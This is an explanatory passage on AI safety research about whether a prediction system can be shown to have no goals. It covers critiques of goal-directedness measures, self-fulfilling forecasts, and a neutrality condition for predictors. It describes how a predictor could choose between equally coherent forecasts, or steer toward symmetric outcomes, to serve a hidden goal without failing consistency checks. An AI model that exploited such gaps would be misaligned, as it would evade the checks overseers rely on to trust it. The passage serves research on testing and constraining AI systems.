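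### Doubts about showing that a predictor has no goals

Some critics question whether any test could show that a system lacks goals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine a definition under which a mouse has the goal of reaching cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its movements. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good, so random wandering looks the same as an optimal search. It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether a goal is general, such as eating cheese, or more specific, such as eating a particular piece.

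Looking inside the system doesn't avoid the second problem, because researchers still have to specify which goals they are looking for. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness isn't objective and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. If they are right, failing to find a goal may only mean that the tester considered the wrong ones. *Math for AI safety* (2026), however, treats defining "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure them as an open mathematical problem.

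The line between predictors and agents is also disputed. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a question-answering system that interacts with a persistent world is an agent whose actions are text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that people may view such a system as an agent, and points to forecasts that affect their own outcomes. For example, depositors may leave their money in a bank if the forecast risk of a run is 5%, but withdraw it if the forecast is 90%. Either forecast could be coherent and accurate, so a predictor could choose between them to serve a goal without failing any consistency check. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to separate code that follows explicit, audited criteria.

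Questions with impossible conditions give a predictor similar freedom. If B has probability zero, both sides of the rule P(A|B)P(B) = P(B|A)P(A) are zero whatever the predictor answers for P(A|B). The 2025 paper proposes rejecting such questions.

Bengio and colleagues define a kind of neutrality so that they don't have to define a goal. If two futures are interchangeable under the prior, swapping them shouldn't change the predictor's answers. Suppose a marker starts at 0 and moves left or right at random, and released forecasts can influence its moves. A predictor that steered the marker towards +5 would violate this condition, because it would treat left and right differently. But the condition wouldn't rule out steering towards 0, which treats left and right symmetrically. The condition is also hard to test from a predictor's answers alone, since the tester must first find two interchangeable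 futures.
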